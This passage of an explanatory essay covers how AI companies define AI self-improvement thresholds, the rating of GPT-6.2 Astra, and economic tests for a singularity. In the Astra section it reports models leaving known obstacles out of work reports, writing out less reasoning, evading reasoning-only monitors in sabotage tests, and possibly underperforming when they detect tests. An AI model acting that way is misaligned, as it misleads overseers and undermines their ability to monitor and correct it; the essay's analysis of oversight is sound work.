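| Anthropic, 2025 policy, lower level | Job | Replace an entry-level remote researcher |
| Anthropic, current policy | Speed | Double the pace of progress |
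| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed | Make progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Job | Replace any team that improves AI algorithms, at similar cost |

A model can transform research without being able to do any whole job. A threshold that requires full automation of an entry-level researcher's work includes the parts that AI does worst, such as remembering what a colleague said last month. A model that did 95 percent of the job would not meet it, even if it made the whole company much faster. OpenAI's High level avoids this problem because it depends on how much the model helps, not on whether it can replace anyone.

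Levels based on speed are closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion, but a company can confirm them only after progress has sped up. If OpenAI takes "several months" to mean four, it would have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it could be sure that progress was five times as fast. The other sign of a Critical model, the superhuman research scientist, could give earlier warning.

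The levels are also much further apart than their names suggest. METR's July guess about how much computing power limits research, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate that it counts for two-thirds, allow a rough comparison. If each AI assistant is worth as much as the researcher it helps, High means twice as much research labour.

| Level | Overall speed of progress | Researcher productivity needed, from METR's guess | Researcher productivity needed, if compute counts for two-thirds |
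|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| A doubling, as in Anthropic's policy | 2 times | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| OpenAI, Critical, by speed | 5 times | 19 times | 125 times |

These figures count AI only as extra labour, and less labour would be enough if AI also chose better experiments. Even so, a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold long before it reached Anthropic's threshold, and a company could pass Anthropic's threshold while still far from OpenAI's Critical threshold.

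The comparison also depends on the starting point. OpenAI measures from 2024, while METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. If AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, Anthropic is just short of a doubling. Google DeepMind gives a doubling only as an example, so it could reasonably call a 1.7-fold acceleration substantial.

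### What a company has to do

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires strong security, chiefly to prevent theft of the model. At a Critical rating, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

A Critical rating doesn't necessarily stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which both meet its definition of Critical in cybersecurity, because it considered its safeguards sufficient. A model meets that definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI could likewise release a model rated Critical for self-improvement.

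Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if an AI system could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to strengthen security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the system pursuing goals of its own. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, and put more weight on publishing regular risk reports.

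Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for its automation level than for its acceleration level. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe. For the AI research levels, it also does this before large-scale use inside the company. The internal review matters because a model that does AI research can do most of its good or harm before any customer uses it.

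### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of its three models reached High for self-improvement. On November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that one of two new models, Astra, reached High and the other, Sol, did not.

OpenAI called Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier. The phrase also means that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, had not reached it.

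OpenAI explained the rating in its launch post, which *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes at length on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI assessed Astra as equivalent to "an additional, highly capable research engineer" for every researcher, relative to 2024. In the system card, OpenAI separated the evaluations it used to decide on the High rating from those it reported only for information. The following day, it published an update on how agents were affecting its research, with figures on agent use, researchers' time and experiments.

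The rating imposes a sharp cutoff on what looks like fairly gradual improvement. According to ptd, Astra scored 62.1 and Sol 57.3 on the intelligence index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 64.6, but OpenAI's levels don't apply to it. A general index may still miss differences in research ability.

A test from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, comes closer to measuring those. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, contributed by about 60 AI researchers. Each task begins with a working solution and has a best possible score. An agent's result is the share of the gap between the starting solution's score and the best possible score that it closes on a hidden test, much as in the weak-to-strong project. Here, though, the best possible score can be perfection,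 such as an error of zero, which may be impossible to reach.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models tested, closing 29.7 percent of the gap on average. Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent, and three models, including GPT-6 Astra, closed 25 to 26 percent. GPT-6 Astra was below OpenAI's High threshold and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it, although their scores on this test differ by only four or five points. On pre-training tasks, which concern the long first stage of building a model, no system averaged more than 6.2 percent.

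Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating of "High for AI Self-Improvement", because a model can be very useful as a research engineer's assistant without being able to build its own successor. The rating is therefore little evidence of whether a loop of self-improvement can sustain itself.

After the rating, OpenAI released Astra with what it called its "strongest safeguards yet". It also tightened internal security against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the level instead of finding a way around it. He thinks the extra monitoring has some value but doubts it would be enough when it mattered most.

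Some of OpenAI's findings support his doubts. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles in reports on their work, which is a flaw in a research assistant. They also generally wrote out less of their reasoning at comparable settings, which made them harder to monitor. In some sabotage tests, they were more likely than earlier models to evade monitors that could see only their reasoning. They rarely evaded monitors that could see everything they did, so the result supports closer monitoring but doesn't show that monitoring has failed.

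### Making a decision when the tests are too easy

A company can use a test to rule out a dangerous ability only while its models fail the test. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had saturated most of the automatic tests Anthropic had used to show that its systems could not replace an entry-level researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to make its determination. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher even after three months of work on better tools.

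METR objected to this survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

A sample of 16 can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten of the company's researchers believed that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time, and a sample of 15 about 21 percent. The missing response therefore changes the odds only slightly, and matters more as a sign of how carefully Anthropic handled the main evidence for an important decision.

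Even with a larger survey, the company would have to interpret the answers. If five of 100 people said yes, they might have misunderstood the question, or they might be the only ones who had learned to use the model well. The respondents also worked for the company whose product they were judging. But they used the model every day for the work in question, and no benchmark covered that work nearly as well.

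Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it had less need to determine precisely whether a model had reached the threshold that required one. A company can adopt a safeguard early when the burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent, as it is with a report. Stopping development is a far greater burden, so a company would want better evidence before doing it.

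Measuring the pace of progress also requires judgement. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a computer by letting it try, but to find out whether AI has doubled the pace of research, they have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without it. Anthropic's private central estimate in August was just below the twofold threshold, so a small change in method could have raised it to the threshold.

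By November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. The warning appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to mention any serious risk in an S-1, so the warning is not a forecast that Anthropic will meet the threshold, but it is good evidence that the company could not rule this out.

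New tests may not restore the earlier certainty. OpenAI found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model detected when it was being tested. A model that detects a test might deliberately do badly, and Mowshowitz worries about this possibility in Astra's biology results. If a model did this on tests of AI research, the company could rate its capability too low.

### Should companies judge themselves?

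An obvious criticism of these policies is that the company selling the model also defines the threshold, chooses the evidence, judges the result and can rewrite the rules. Anthropic changed both its measure and its commitments within a year. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A revision can be sensible, as when "an entry-level researcher" turned out to be a poor measure of how fast research was moving. But when a company changes a threshold just as models are approaching it, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the new one is better or only more convenient for the company.

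Companies can reply that nobody else gets the evidence in time. Chan and colleagues agree that much of it exists only inside the companies, which use their newest systems for research before releasing them. Substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing. Independent reviews also take time. METR took eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's progress. In that time, a company working at five times its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 55 weeks.

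This reply makes a convincing case that the evidence has to come from the company, but it doesn't follow that only the company should interpret it. Banks know their own accounts better and sooner than anyone else, and regulators still require them to report those accounts in a standard form. The two ratings of 2026 suggest that companies don't always choose the most flattering answer, since OpenAI gave its own model the higher rating. But that rating still allowed OpenAI to release the model, and nobody has seen how a company would rate a model if a higher rating meant stopping work.

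Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making reports mandatory. They find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Under their proposal, companies would give standardised information to governments and independent auditors.

| Purpose | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an explosion is likely | How far compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress, and how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour |
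| Noticing that one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI produces, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient |
| Judging whether people are still in control | How the company decides to use its research systems more widely, where they affect high-stakes decisions, who oversees them, and what has gone wrong |

Regular reports in a fixed format would make it harder for a company to publish only its good figures, and would let governments compare companies. They would also show trends between model releases, when no system card is due. But a company could still influence the numbers. If an engineer suggests an experiment and an AI agent designs it, runs it and writes it up, the company could raise or lower its reported share of AI contributions by choosing which of them to credit.

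Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent evaluation by accredited private auditors or public bodies, and fund outside work on better measurements. An evaluator with a legal right to the data would be in a stronger position than METR, which depended on Anthropic's permission and could not publish much of its most informative evidence. It could also evaluate models that a company was using only internally.

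Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Someone would have to decide beforehand which readings should trigger which response. Chan and colleagues list indicators but no trigger levels, so a government that adopted the list would still have to set the levels itself, a choice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each made differently.

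## Looking for a singularity in economic data

Measurements of AI research cover only a few companies, and much of the evidence is confidential. Economic output is easier to examine because governments have published figures on it for decades, and a singularity that transformed everyday life should change those figures. In the economic version of a singularity, the growth rate keeps rising instead of settling at a higher level.

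### Growth that speeds up

Suppose an economy starts with an output of 100 and grows at 2.5 percent a year. If that rate never changes, growth is exponential and output doubles about every 28 years. Now suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

| Year | Output if growth stays at 2.5% | Output if growth rises with output | Growth rate if it rises with output |
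|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 165 | 200 | 5% |
| 30 | 212 | 400 | 10% |
| 35 | 240 | 800 | 20% |
| 39 | 265 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 40 | 272 | Infinite | Infinite |

Suppose growth rises so that each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that takes 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. A real economy could follow this curve only until it reached some limit. One day before the final date, output would have to double in 12 hours, and an hour before it, in 30 minutes. Nobody can build factories or deliver goods that fast. Building a factory takes some minimum time, as Ord points out about each cycle of AI research, and energy and materials would run short well before the final day.

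Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, as it would if the growth rate doubled every ten years.

### Nordhaus's two routes

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether the American economy is heading for growth of this kind. He points out that better computers need not make an economy grow faster, because people still need goods such as food, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Whether growth speeds up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between information and everything else. He looks for such substitution in what consumers buy and how businesses produce.

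On the demand side, suppose that productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and 1 percent in handicrafts, and that consumers at first spend half their money on each. Consumption then starts out growing by about 5.5 percent a year. If σ is below 1, people spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts as information gets cheaper, and growth falls towards 1 percent. Economists call this "Baumol's cost disease". If σ is above 1, spending moves towards information and growth rises towards 10 percent. Growth can't exceed that rate, so the demand side alone cannot produce a singularity.

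Nordhaus tested the demand side with official figures on 89 categories of American consumer spending, going back to 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods as a group gained share as they became cheaper, but the group's six categories showed no consistent pattern.

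The supply side has no such ceiling. In Nordhaus's model, businesses produce with labour and "information capital", which improves at a constant rate. If σ is above 1, they rely more and more on information capital, and eventually it does nearly all the work, including making more of itself. Output then grows at a rate of

*h* + *s* × (output ÷ capital),

where *h* is the yearly improvement in information capital and *s* is the share of output that people invest. Suppose *h* is 10 percent, *s* is 20 percent, and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Output grows by 10 + 10 = 20 percent. About seven years later, each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output, and growth is 10 + 20 = 30 percent. The rate keeps rising without limit, though output never becomes infinite on any particular date.

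When Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, *h* at 10 percent and σ at 1.25, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Almost all income went to the owners of capital, but wages were growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, because even a tiny share of the enormous output was a lot of money.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The model therefore has no counterpart to Good's machine that designs a better machine. An economy could have Nordhaus's singularity without an intelligence explosion if machines could replace labour easily enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds a feedback loop by making capital more productive as the economy accumulates data. Output in that model can become infinite in finite time, even when each extra piece of data helps much less than the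 last and labour and capital are hard to substitute at first.

### Six tests for the supply side

Nordhaus proposed six signs that should appear in American data if a supply-side singularity were approaching.

| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data put it close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
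| Capital's share of income is rising | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It was rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from information technology show up in other industries | Productivity outside information technology was not accelerating | Negative |

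Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends to estimate when growth would pass 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity. In his simulation, that happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

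These dates are the weakest part of his analysis, with much less evidence behind them than his finding that growth was not yet accelerating. Extending a straight line tends to give too late a date for a process that is supposed to accelerate. The timing also depends heavily on σ, which he couldn't estimate precisely from the data. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, the effective amount of capital per worker must grow nearly 7,800-fold if σ is 1.25, as in the simulation, but only 36-fold if σ is 2.

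### The tests since 2017

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a revised set of these tests every month. It keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It omits σ and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to estimate reliably and regularly. It also omits the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio could fall in a highly automated economy if each machine produced more and more. One of Nordhaus's three negative results may therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

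The tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and energy use. For each, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent reading higher than 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 95 percent counts as strong evidence.

In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and R&D. Four gave mild evidence, and six were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

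If every trend had gone flat in 2010, chance would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong categories, so six is more than expected. But several of the indicators are related, and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. For example, capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus wrote, years before ChatGPT, and its "strong" rating means only that it has kept rising.

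### Output and productivity in late 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.6 percent. Quarterly growth varies a lot, and productivity growth over longer periods looks ordinary.

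| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

After a weak decade, growth has recovered to slightly above its long-run average. Total output in the same part of the economy grew 2.6 percent over the year, about an eighth of Nordhaus's threshold.

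Workers' pay fell to 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's broad definition counts all other income as capital's, which puts capital's share at 47.3 percent. If that share keeps rising at his rate of 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80 percent around 2096. That is close to the date he calculated, despite a decade of rapid progress in AI since then.

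It is also unclear how much of the recovery in productivity is due to AI. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment or use it more intensively, even if technology doesn't improve. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for both. That measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity was still small and that the recent improvement probably came from causes that predate generative AI. They noted that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

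Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), sees a larger effect. He pointed out that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and took this to mean that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". That may be true of the industry that adopted AI first but not yet of the whole economy.

The economist Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between these. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) reports Furman's estimate that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Furman expected productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, rather than the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. By November he saw signs of AI's effect "if you squint", but called them "debatable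 and not large".

Spending on AI is much easier to see than its results. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated that Americans were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to calculate what would have happened without the boom. He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent when combined with the accompanying rise in share prices.

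The effect is small mainly because of imports, which don't count toward GDP. The boom had raised spending by 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, mostly computers and communications equipment. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing.

He deliberately excludes anything AI does to make workers or machines more productive. His estimate measures the effect of building data centres, which would be much the same if the computers inside them turned out to be useless. Even a far larger construction boom would therefore be poor evidence of an economic singularity.

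### Would the figures show an explosion in time?

The obvious objection to these tests is that economic statistics lag behind events. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, argues that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in them. New technology spreads slowly through businesses and can reduce productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Furman told Feng that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI and have not yet benefited, while perhaps a tenth of firms have made large gains.

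Economic statistics can't rule out that an intelligence explosion has begun inside AI companies. If AI research began to accelerate in January 2026 and made five years' progress by December, most businesses would still be learning to use the models they had bought at the start of the year, and productivity figures would look much as they do now. Even growth figures that already include AI's effects may be little help in predicting what comes next, since explosive and ordinary growth look alike for 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's simulation.

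Interest rates might give an earlier signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as mild evidence in July, after rating them neutral in an earlier version of the tracker. But in Furman's less dramatic explanation, the data centre boom has added to demand in an economy already near full employment, and the central bank has to raise rates in response.

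Economic statistics may also miss AI's benefits altogether, for example because many AI services are free or improve faster than statisticians can record. Nordhaus's sixth test addresses this. If other industries were using information technology that was much better than official figures showed, their output would rise without any visible cause. No such rise had appeared up to 2014. The test would work for AI tools that businesses use, but it would miss free services that people use at home.

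The lag also cannot last indefinitely if the singularity resembles what most writers have described. Good expected people to hand scientific and technological problems over to machines, and it would be strange if that never changed production. Kurzweil accepted that his forecasts have consequences for productivity. In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he wrote that productivity should be "markedly increasing" if technology is causing net job losses, and he was puzzled that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, goes further and defines the singularity as a period of "utterly transformative economic growth". Vinge's version is the hardest to test this way, because the future could become unpredictable before output rose, or without output rising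 at all.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the economy would look if AI transformed it by 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income, as the paper measures it, falls from 60 to 45 percent. Spread evenly over four years, that is a fall of nearly 4 percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found. A fall that fast would stand out even in figures that statisticians later revise.
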